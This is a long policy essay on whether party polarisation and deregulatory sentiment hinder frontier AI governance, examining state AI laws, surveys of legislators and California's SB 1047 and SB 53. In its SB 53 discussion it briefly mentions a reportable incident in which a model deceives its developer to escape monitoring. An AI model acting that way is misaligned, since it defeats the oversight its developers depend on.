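# Whether Polarised Politics and Deregulatory Sentiment Impair the Governance of Advanced AI

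## The two claims, the objection and how to test them

The governance of advanced AI covers the laws, public agencies and company commitments that shape how firms build and release the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Specialists call these systems frontier models, and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, frontier developers. Since about 2023, governments have tried to write rules for them, but many of the attempts have stalled, failed or not lasted. Two common explanations are conflict between political parties and a widespread belief that regulation does more harm than good. People who doubt both often reply that law could not keep up with such a fast-moving technology anyway, so the political obstacles make little difference.

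### What the rules would do

Most proposals draw on the same few measures. Testing checks a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build weapons or break into computer networks. Disclosure rules require a developer to publish its safety plans and test results, and incident reporting rules require it to tell an authority when something goes wrong. Audits let outsiders check whether the developer does what it has promised. The most forceful measure is a government power to stop a release. The other measures mainly produce information, so they prevent harm only if somebody acts on it.

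Leading American laboratories already hold back their most advanced models for fear of misuse, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, though no law requires them to. The case for a legal requirement rests on who bears the harm and how competition affects voluntary restraint.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for two decades, makes both points in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would leave the matter to them and the company. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, he thinks cities and countries can each try their own laws. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, he thinks treaties are needed. On competition, he argues that a chief executive who tried to shut down a leading laboratory would be replaced,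 and that if one company collapsed, its rivals would buy its chips.

Yudkowsky forecasts an AI far more intelligent than humans that kills everyone, and wants an international halt to the development of more capable systems. One can accept the structure of his argument without accepting the forecast. It applies equally to a model that helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital never agreed to the risk, and a developer that delays its model to reduce the risk may lose sales to one that does not. Companies have voluntarily withheld models, evidently forgoing some revenue, which counts against the bleakest version of the argument. It is much less certain that they would continue to do so after a rival released something comparable.

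### Polarisation and deregulatory sentiment

Polarisation is the moving apart of political parties, and it comes in two forms. One is issue polarisation, the distance between their policy positions. In June 2026 the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members of the US Congress by their public statements and bills on AI, for NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*. Mathur rated nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans as generally positive towards AI and nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats as generally critical. Under 15 per cent of each party held the other party's majority view. Mathur acknowledges that the sorting was subjective, and about a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" after Mathur wrote to members' offices, but the gap is too wide for such corrections to close.

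Affective polarisation is dislike of the other side. Surveys usually measure it by having people rate both parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and taking the difference. Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2018), in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, report that the gap grew from about 23 degrees in 1978 to about 41 in 2016, mostly because people came to like the opposing party less. They distinguish this from disagreement on issues, since dislike can grow even while positions converge. Parties that disagree on an issue can still look for a compromise, but if they detest each other they may reject a bill because of who wrote it.

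Deregulatory sentiment is a standing presumption, in any party, that new regulation does more harm than good. Opposing one badly drafted bill is not enough to show it. Representative Tom McClintock, a California Republican, gave a clear example when he told NOTUS, "The less government is involved in this, the better."

Polarisation and deregulatory sentiment can each occur without the other. Congress was as polarised as ever in 2025 when it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires websites to remove them on request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The Senate passed it unanimously, according to Senator Amy Klobuchar's office in *Bipartisan Klobuchar Bill to Protect Online Privacy and Combat Explicit Deepfakes*, and the House passed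 it by 409 votes to 2. This was an easy case because the victims were identifiable and nobody had to forecast the harm. The Act shows that a polarised Congress can legislate on AI, but it is weak evidence about whether Congress can legislate on frontier models.

The early internet is the opposite case. *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) describes a first phase of internet policy, beginning in the 1990s, in which large majorities of "new Democrats" and free-market conservatives saw technology companies as a force for good. Both parties favoured a light touch, so partisan disagreement does little to explain the absence of strict rules in those years.

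### The polarisation claim

Set out as premises, the claim that polarisation impairs the governance of advanced AI runs as follows.

1. Some risks of advanced AI call for binding public rules, because developers will not manage them well enough on their own.
2. A lasting rule usually needs votes from both parties. In the US Senate, for example, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to proceed (the filibuster).
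3. Parties that stand far apart, or that loathe each other, withhold those votes even from measures that many of their members would accept.
4. The parties are dividing over AI safety in particular.
5. Governments therefore adopt fewer rules than they otherwise would, adopt them later, and adopt them in forms that the next government can easily undo.

No single author argues for all of this. Yudkowsky argues that law is needed but does not blame party conflict for its absence, and says some politicians have proved more sensible than libertarian books had led him to expect. The AI researcher Richard Ngo comes closest to arguing the rest, in *Twitter thread on politics of AI safety*. Ngo sees Democrats and Republicans moving apart over whether to favour AI safety or acceleration, and fears that institutions will lock in whatever position they reach. This would happen through preference falsification,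 in which people who privately agree with a dissenter join in condemning the dissenter to follow the party line. Ngo also expects startling advances in AI to disrupt the consensus periodically, and thinks advocates should have bipartisan proposals ready for those moments.

Other mechanisms don't require anyone to hide an opinion. A party may block a popular bill to deny its opponents the credit. When few voters follow a subject, a busy legislator may simply vote against whatever the other side proposes.

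Political scientists disagree about how far polarisation stops Congress from legislating in general. Gridlock occurs when many lawmakers want to change the law but no proposal clears every required vote. In *Polarized We Govern*, Sarah Binder took the issues on which *The New York Times* had published at least four editorials during each Congress from 1947 to 2012, and checked which ended in deadlock. The share rose to about 75 per cent over that period. Curry and Lee (2026), in *Congress as Problem Solver*, reply that today's Congress enacts at least as much legislation by volume as it did in the 1980s and 1990s. Over the past fifty years the average new law has passed with 77 votes in the Senate and 78 per cent of the House, and polarisation has hardly changed those figures.

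The two findings are compatible, because Binder counts problems left unsolved, while Curry and Lee's vote shares describe only the bills that passed. Curry and Lee also followed 312 priorities that majority parties announced between 1985 and 2024. About half (152) became law, and the majority passed only 14 per cent of those over the minority's opposition. More often it gave up the contentious parts of its plan. This strongly supports the premise that lasting rules need both parties, but it counts against any blanket claim that polarised legislatures do nothing. The argument about AI therefore depends mainly on whether the parties have divided over AI itself. That division is recent. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) finds openings for bipartisan AI policy between 2017 and 2022, and in 2024 a House task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats still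 agreed on 85 recommendations.

Legislatures also fail to act for reasons unrelated to party. In *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), a reply to Yudkowsky, the LessWrong writer Kuperman points out that most Americans have favoured legal marijuana since 2013, but the federal ban has not changed. He concludes that Congress neglects even popular measures unless members fear losing their seats. If Kuperman is right, a Congress without partisan hostility might have neglected AI as well.

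Polarisation can also produce more law in some places and less in others. After American gun policy became a partisan cause in the years following the late 1970s, some states allowed people to carry guns without a permit, while others let courts remove guns from people who seem dangerous. Someone who thinks a few disclosure rules for AI would suffice can accept that pattern, but it is close to useless for someone who wants uniform rules everywhere, as Yudkowsky does.

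### The deregulation claim

The claim about deregulatory sentiment shares its starting point with the polarisation claim and then takes a different route.

1. Some risks of advanced AI call for binding public rules.
2. Many lawmakers and officials, in more than one party, presume that a new rule will do more harm than good, and want proof to the contrary before they act.
3. The gravest harms from advanced AI lie in the future, so advocates can seldom supply that proof in time.
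4. Governments therefore fail to act even where the parties do not quarrel.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, made a similar argument in 2025. It said a campaign to portray regulation as the enemy of innovation had succeeded under both parties. By its account, the Biden administration ended by presenting government as an enabler of the AI industry, the Trump administration made this its main message, and a similar reluctance to regulate spread to the European Union. The institute also notes that eight Democratic members of Congress opposed a 2024 safety bill in California, largely out of concern for the state's innovation economy.

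This shows that resistance to AI rules crosses party lines. It is weaker evidence of a sincere presumption against regulation, because the account doesn't separate belief from self-interest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called regulation "essential" before Congress in 2023 and fifteen months later was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision. That looks more like a company adjusting to political conditions than a change of philosophy. The institute is also an awkward ally for people worried about extinction, because it complains that their concerns drew attention away from harms that AI systems already cause.

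The general public does not hold the presumption. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of citizens in many countries, finds strong support for regulation and a preference for safety over innovation. People's perception of AI's risks predicts their views better than their ideology does. The second premise therefore has to be about people in office, and there is stronger evidence for that version. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), an analysis of speeches in 33 parliaments, finds that the main conflict over AI and work is whether governments should speed up adoption or constrain it. The radical left leans furthest towards constraint, while Greens divide evenly. The speeches concern jobs, though, and a member who wants to subsidise AI in factories may still favour safety tests for frontier models.

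The two claims are worth separating because they lead to different predictions. If polarisation is the obstacle, a state or country under one party's control should legislate fairly easily, but its rules should be at risk when the other party takes over. If deregulatory sentiment is the obstacle, one-party control should help little, and elections should matter only when they bring in people with a different view of regulation.

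### The pacing objection

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law governing it. Legislatures take years to pass a law and agencies take longer to apply it, while frontier models change within months. A rule written for today's models may regulate the wrong thing by the time it takes effect. In that case, little is lost when a bill fails in committee, and gridlock may even prevent a bad law that would be hard to repeal. Some critics add that regulation can itself increase the danger. Even if politics does block rules, both claims also assume that those rules would have done some good, and the objection is that they might not have.

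### Four tests

Laws on AI differ so much in scope and ambition that a simple count of them would mislead. Four questions make the comparison fairer.

1. Did a binding rule or a public capacity come into being? A capacity means staff, laboratories or legal powers that let a government find out what models can do. Soft law, meaning standards and commitments that shape conduct but that no court can directly enforce, does not pass by itself.
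2. How long did it take, from the first serious proposal to legal effect?
3. Did it survive a change of government?
4. Did it fit the technology when it took effect? A rule fits if it covers the models that pose the risk and asks for something developers can do.

Some of the delay is due to the ordinary electoral calendar. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, the policy writer Anton Leicht forecast deadlock in Washington until the midterm elections of November 2026, partly because politicians do not like to settle an issue they want to campaign on.

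Whether a rule survives matters because polarisation affects what kind of rules governments make as well as how many. Presidents who lack votes in Congress are tempted to act alone, often by executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies that the next president can revoke. Courts also frequently block or overturn such actions, according to the Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship*. An order may pass the first two tests within weeks but fail the third, survival, after one election.

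Only the question about fit bears directly on the pacing objection, which is stronger if late rules tend to fit badly and much weaker if they still fit after years of delay. The TAKE IT DOWN Act illustrates the tests. It is binding, and it went from the Senate's vote to the president's signature in about three months, with a further year for websites to set up their removal process. No new president has yet had the chance to undo it. Newer image generators do not make it obsolete, because it regulates the publication of images, whatever software made them.

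### Rival explanations

A failed bill is not by itself evidence for either claim, because at least four other things could have caused the failure, possibly in combination.

Lobbying can defeat a rule even if nobody in office opposes it on principle. Semafor reported in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Leading the Future, a fund of about $100 million, chose as its first target Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind a state bill on AI safety standards. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay, reports that industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society groups had. Such meetings show access, but not necessarily influence. Better evidence of influence would be a provision that disappears after companies object to it, or a lawmaker whose position shifts when the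 money arrives. Lobbying may also feed deregulatory sentiment, which would make the two hard to separate.

Fear of falling behind China is a separate motive for holding back on regulation. Mathur found it to be a recurring theme among Republicans in Congress, and some Democrats share it. A lawmaker with this motive has little reason to oppose measures that barely slow developers down, such as incident reporting. If they reject those too, fear of China is probably not the whole explanation. Ngo suspects that Washington's hostility to China is already entrenched, so lawmakers may keep making the argument even after they privately stop believing it.

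Leading researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is, as Kuperman concedes, so a legislator may also be waiting in good faith for better evidence. Such a legislator would probably vote to fund testing in the meantime, or support reporting rules that would produce that evidence.

Finally, opponents may have considered the proposal and rejected it on its merits. Mehlman and Perault give the example of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, which rarely agree on technology policy. Both warned the British Parliament that large AI companies could turn regulation to their own advantage. That is a substantive objection, and it may well be correct about some licensing schemes. Researchers can distinguish it from a blanket presumption against rules by following a bill through its amendments. Critics with a specific objection should soften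 their opposition once the drafters address it.

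## Early state AI laws, 2019 to 2022, and how party lines formed

American states were writing AI laws before Congress took up frontier models. The political scientists Jacobson and colleagues found openings for bipartisan policy in those years, and studied how they arose and why they narrowed. They surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and followed five laws on bail, hiring, insurance and facial recognition through hearings and votes in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. None of the laws covers frontier models, and the survey closed months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The study is useful here because it covers legislators' views on AI before either party had a settled position.

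### What state legislators wanted

The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2 per cent. None were in California or Texas. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, against 54 per cent of all state legislators. People who answer a survey about AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so the survey's percentages are rough.

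Most respondents in both parties wanted to start regulating AI at once rather than wait until more was known. Overall, 65 per cent chose this option, with no significant difference between the parties. Social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans. About 96 per cent of respondents wanted "careful management" of AI, though the phrase does not imply support for any particular policy.

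Democrats and Republicans disagreed about what government should do. Among Democrats, 67 per cent chose formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Another 53 per cent of Republicans wanted governments to monitor AI and offer incentives without formal rules, and 8 per cent preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Support for building AI expertise within government was also about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans. That gap matters for frontier models because a government without expertise has to rely on developers' accounts of what their models can do.

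About 45 per cent of respondents supported a fairly concrete duty, requiring companies to carry out risk assessments for certain AI products, and again there was no significant difference between the parties. The sample included only about 40 Democrats, though, so a moderate gap could easily have gone undetected.

Jacobson and colleagues also looked for patterns across 91 legislators' answers to twelve of the questions. The main dimension, which explained 54 per cent of the variation, ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern for ethics and regulation, and had little relation to party. Party differences appeared mainly in a second dimension, which explained 21 per cent. Legislators therefore differed over how far to restrain AI, but in early 2022 those differences did not yet follow party lines closely.

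The answers on formal regulation make it harder to separate polarisation from deregulatory sentiment. A third of the Democrats also preferred something short of formal rules, but this reluctance was much more common among Republicans. A party-line vote may therefore come from hostility between the parties or simply from different views about regulation.

### Four triggers of partisanship

Jacobson and colleagues argue that four features of a proposal decide whether legislators treat a new issue as a party matter.

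1. The problem definition is the harm that the sponsors say they want to fix. Software that nobody can inspect is a new problem on which the parties have no history. Racial discrimination is an old one on which they have a long history.
2. The policy tool is what the law makes people do. A duty to notify someone is light, while a ban or a new regulator raises the familiar argument about the size of government.
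3. The stakeholders are the people who testify and lobby. Republicans in the survey ranked private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did as voices worth hearing. On ethical questions, both parties on average put academics second out of seven groups.
4. The policy area, which political scientists call a subsystem, is the established field to which the bill belongs, such as criminal justice or education. Each field has its own interest groups and its own habitual arguments.

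The survey shows how much the policy area matters. The table gives the share of each party who thought the risks of a particular use of AI outweighed its benefits.

| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Predicting crime for the police | 51% | 18% |
| Automating jobs | 30% | 18% |
| Recommending content and products | 53% | 48% |
| Self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

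The parties were far apart on policing and weapons, where they had disagreed long before AI, but close together on self-driving cars and recommendations. Because AI touches so many fields, a bill's sponsor has some freedom to choose which field it falls under. Jacobson and colleagues call this subsystem shopping. It resembles the older idea of venue shopping, in which advocates look for the friendliest court, committee or agency, but a subsystem shopper tries to change what kind of issue legislators think they are voting on.

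### Idaho's bail law

Courts use pretrial risk assessment tools to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime while on bail. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019), as introduced that February, would have banned these tools until tests showed them to be "free of bias", meaning that they predicted equally well, with balanced error rates, for people in legally protected groups and for everyone else. The sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, told the television station KTVB that he was responding to racial disparities in the scores.

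The bias test met opposition in committee. Representative Hartgen denied that the tools were biased in this way. Mark Manweiler, speaking for the state's criminal defence lawyers, thought the existing bail system plainly unfair to people without money, and feared that the bill would block the reform meant to replace it because of a speculative problem. Chaney and the bill's other supporters then shifted their argument to secrecy, since the companies that build the tools would not reveal how the tools weigh each factor. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. This helped turn a criminal justice bill into one about government software in general.

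The bill narrowly passed out of committee, and the legislature removed the bias test. The final version passed the Senate 33 to 0 and the House 60 to 0, according to *ID H0118* (2019) from the bill-tracking service LegiScan. The governor signed it seven weeks after its introduction.

This was only partly the move to a softer policy tool that Jacobson and colleagues describe. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019), the enacted text, opens the data and records behind each risk assessment tool to public inspection and testing. It also adds a right, missing from the original bill, for the parties to a criminal case to see the calculations behind the defendant's score. The first draft stopped companies from using trade secrets to withhold this material in criminal cases, and the final text extended that ban to civil cases. In MuckRock's *Idaho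 legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, Chaney said that losing the tools altogether would be better than using biased ones, and hoped that outsiders would use the disclosures to expose any bias. The ACLU of Idaho's *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019) supported the bill but asked for something stronger.

The unanimous vote is weaker evidence of cooperation between the parties than it looks, because Republicans dominated the legislature. They also had the support of the American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers and played a central part in drafting the bill. Its members lose business when courts release more defendants without money bail, which risk assessment tools make easier. Frontier models also threaten many established industries, but those industries will probably lobby about jobs and copyright before safety testing.

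### Two Illinois hiring laws

Illinois began with a light duty on employers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 101-0260* requires them to tell job applicants if AI will analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. The final votes were 58 to 0 in the Senate and 115 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL HB2557* (2019). Only three witnesses registered a position at one House hearing. All supported the bill, and two represented the Chamber of Commerce.

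The most serious criticism came from a Democrat, Representative Flowers, who thought the bill gave employers permission to use a discriminatory technology. "You're giving them a way out," Flowers said in the House debate, according to TechTarget's *A backlash emerges over automated interviewing*. Representative Andrade replied that companies were already using the software and that the bill was a first step.

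The second step, in 2021, dealt with race directly. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 102-0047*, an employer that relies solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person must report the race and ethnicity of applicants, and a state department checks the figures for racial bias. The amendment contained no means of enforcement, and Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water". Other Republicans still thought it too burdensome for small businesses, and a small bloc of them voted against it in each chamber. The word "solely" also leaves a large gap, since an employer could probably avoid the duty by having a recruiter look over the results.

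### Two Colorado laws

Colorado's 2021 law on insurance caused the sharpest party conflict of the five. Insurers increasingly set prices using outside data and predictive models, which can disadvantage a racial group even if race is not an input. The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) forbids insurers from using such data and models to discriminate unfairly. It directs the state's insurance commissioner to write rules requiring insurers to explain their data, test for discrimination and have their chief risk officer attest that controls are in place.

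All four triggers were present. The bill was presented as a response to discrimination, and it imposed duties on private companies in consumer protection, an area the parties had fought over for years. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or demanded drastic changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. Nieberg (2021) reported for the Associated Press that the bill cleared its first Senate committee by four votes to three, with only Democrats in favour. Jacobson and colleagues describe its final passage, by 21 to 14 in the Senate and 41 to 23 in the House, as party-line too.

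The law lets the commissioner investigate an insurer's models and use the findings in legal action, so Jacobson and colleagues understate it when they describe it as self-testing and self-reporting without enforcement. Staffing was the more obvious weakness. The commissioner, Michael Conway, told legislators that the department lacked the resources to audit insurers' algorithms, which was a reason for making the companies test themselves. The bill became law in four months, but it allowed no rules to take effect before January 2023, nearly two years after its introduction.

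Colorado regulated facial recognition in 2022, two years before it adopted a much broader AI Act. The Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Facial Recognition* (2022) requires public agencies to give notice before using the technology, publish an accountability report and have a person review any decision with serious consequences. Police generally need a warrant or probable cause to track people with it, and cannot treat a match as the sole basis for probable cause. The enacted law barred only schools from signing new contracts for the technology until July 2025, although Jacobson and colleagues write that it also paused police purchases.

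The bill was demanding, and 33 of its 36 sponsors were Democrats, yet Republican senators split evenly on the final vote, seven for and seven against, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2022). Some of its Republican supporters had vocally opposed the insurance law a year earlier. Jacobson and colleagues give much of the credit to the witnesses. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour, and the only opponents to testify came from the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little experience of lobbying. Police representatives, who might have rallied Republicans against the bill, did not side with the companies. Because the bill covered schools as well as police, the debate was also less like an ordinary fight over crime.

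### The trade-off between agreement and strength

The Illinois laws show the bargain most clearly. Both parties supported a light duty aimed at a vaguely defined problem, but Republican support began to fall when legislators named a specific harm and imposed a slightly heavier duty. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which each party backed a weak rule for its own reasons. Democrats could treat it as a first step, while Republicans could treat it as approval for the technology and a way to head off stricter rules. The researchers infer these motives from the debates, so their account is plausible but unproven. Legislators returned to the subject within two years of the first Illinois law, but they added only a reporting duty that many employers could avoid.

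A frontier AI bill that covers only transparency may pass easily and still leave an agency unsure which dangers to look for, so the vote count is a poor measure of a law's quality.

Colorado's facial recognition law was strict but still won half the Republican senators, which doesn't fit the pattern. The likeliest reason is that its duties fell on government. Idaho's law also mainly governed a public use of software. Of the three laws aimed at private business, Republicans accepted the one requiring notice and consent, divided over the one requiring reporting, and opposed the one regulating insurance. Five laws are too few to settle the matter, but these votes look more like reluctance to burden companies than dislike of Democrats. If partisan hostility alone had driven Republicans, they would have had little reason to help the same Democratic majority pass the facial recognition law a year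 after the insurance fight. Rules for frontier developers also fall on private companies, so the insurance vote is probably a better guide than the facial recognition vote to how Republicans will receive them.

The study may well understate party conflict, because it covers only bills that became law. States considered about 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022 and enacted 19 that dealt specifically with AI. Only six of those regulated anything, and the rest set up studies, promoted the industry or built government capacity. The study cannot show how many of the bills that were not enacted failed because of party conflict, lobbying or lack of time. Jacobson and colleagues cite separate research by Parinandi and others, which found that legislators' own party and ideology mattered increasingly to AI policy, but that one-party control of a state did not explain which states adopted laws. The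 second finding is some evidence against the prediction that states under one-party control legislate easily, although Colorado's Democrats did pass the insurance law on their own votes.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

A second survey covers the period when AI became a subject of everyday conversation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats, and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans.

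In the first wave, in 2022, the parties were 32 points apart on whether government should regulate AI, which supports the smaller survey's finding of a 29-point gap among state legislators on formal regulation. The legislators agreed on starting at once when answering a question about timing, which did not require them to endorse any particular role for government.

By 2023 the partisan gap in support for regulation among local officials had halved to 16 points. Overall support rose by a statistically significant amount, but the difference between the two parties' increases was not significant, so the narrowing may be due to chance. The two survey waves also questioned different people, so the results do not show how many individuals changed their minds. Still, a majority of Republican officials now favoured regulation in principle, which suggests that the party did not have a fixed presumption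 against rules at every level.

Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in support for any of the fifteen policies they asked about, but each official saw only five, so the survey could have missed modest shifts. Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar effects from AI but disagreed more about remedies. Stricter data privacy rules had 80 per cent support and no significant party gap, while Republican support for auditing hiring software for bias was about 0.8 points lower than Democratic support on a five-point scale. The policy closest to frontier safety was regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Across the two years, 72 per cent of officials supported it, with Republican support about 0.6 points lower than Democratic support.

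## Frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York and Illinois passed bills aimed at frontier developers. Democrats ran all three state governments, so Republicans could not have blocked the bills. California's Democratic governor still vetoed the strictest of them, SB 1047, and the laws that followed require much less of companies.

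### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The first version centred on a "positive safety determination", according to Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*. A developer could make one only if it reasonably believed that its model had no hazardous capability and did not come close to having one. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists ten amended versions that followed. Over the course of these amendments, a duty of reasonable care replaced the determination.

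The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Harm on the same scale also counted if an AI system caused it while acting with little human oversight and in a way that would be a serious crime for a person.

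Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and be able to shut it down promptly, along with every copy under the developer's control. It also had to write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and record the tests so that others could repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or deploy it internally.

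Other duties would continue after release. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

The attorney general could sue for damages and ask a court to order a company to stop. If a violation hurt people, damaged property or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a later violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

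### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. In late August the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, called the Assembly vote bipartisan, which overstates Republican support. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists 46 Democrats and two Republicans in favour, with nine Republicans and seven Democrats against. Another 15 members did not vote. At two earlier committee votes, in May and June, all five Republicans present on the roll declined to vote either way, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024).

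Party influenced these votes but did not decide the outcome. Democrats cast almost half the Assembly votes against the bill, and one of them, Jacqui Irwin, had supported it in committee in June.

Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, as did the Center for AI Safety. Much of Silicon Valley and eight Democratic members of Congress opposed it. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as the global centre of the industry.

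Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) gives three main reasons. The bill selected models by their cost and computing power, so it could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous and give the public a "false sense of security". It ignored whether a system handled sensitive data or made critical decisions, so it applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model. It was also not based on empirical analysis of what AI systems could do and how their abilities were developing.

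Newsom accepted much of the case for regulation. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. He had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. On the day of the veto, he announced that experts would help the state plan its next steps, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

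### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Wiener tried again in January 2025 with SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the same computing threshold but imposes most duties only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing harm | Reasonable care; no release if an unreasonable risk remains | No general duty of care and no release ban |
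| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut models down promptly | Dropped |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Dropped; developer describes its use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers working on critical risks | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
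| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; also damages and court orders | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers able to train a covered model | Dropped |
| New state regulator | Board of Frontier Models | Dropped |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's requirement for a safety plan, which it calls a frontier AI framework, but lets the company decide how strict the plan is. SB 1047 required the plan to be good enough to satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care. SB 53 instead lists subjects the plan must cover, such as how the company tests for dangerous abilities and secures its models. The state can fine a company for breaking its own plan, but the company can weaken the plan if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

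The Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published such plans voluntarily. The law therefore matters most if a company wants to stop publishing its plan or ignores the one it has published. This is useful because competition can push companies to abandon voluntary promises, but the law does little about a company whose published plan is poor.

The definition of an incident also shrank, and this matters more than the longer deadline. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, developers must report unauthorised access to the weights, or loss of control of a model, only once it has led to death or injury, unless the incident fits another category. One such category covers a model that deceives its developer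 to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Otherwise, the state will mostly hear about accidents after they have hurt someone, although reports of near misses would be more useful for prevention.

SB 53's fines are small. For the smallest company in the top tier, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and the penalty clause does not cover developers below that tier. But SB 53 is easier to enforce than SB 1047 in one respect, because it allows a fine for failing to publish a required document or for making a misleading statement about risk, whereas SB 1047's percentage penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat. Dropping the damages provision did not give companies immunity, because SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact.

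SB 53 adds some duties of its own. A company in the top tier must summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Without these summaries, the state would learn nothing about a powerful model that a company never releases.

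### Explaining the veto

Newsom signed SB 53 even though it hardly addresses the first objection he raised when he vetoed SB 1047. The law still selects models by computing power, so it would miss the small, specialised models that worried him. The Legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings, which leave dangerous models from smaller companies to future legislation. The law also takes no account of whether a model makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data.

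Newsom wanted rules that could keep up with the technology, but SB 1047 arguably met that aim better than SB 53. It required a state agency to update the computing threshold every year by regulation. Under SB 53, another department can only recommend changes to the Legislature.

The objection about evidence holds up better. The findings in SB 53 cite the work of an expert group and the governor's report on frontier AI policy, neither of which was available in 2024. But the two bills differ most in what companies must do and what they risk if they don't comply. The veto message doesn't mention audits, the shutdown requirement or damages, though these provisions were probably a greater obstacle than the threshold Newsom emphasised.

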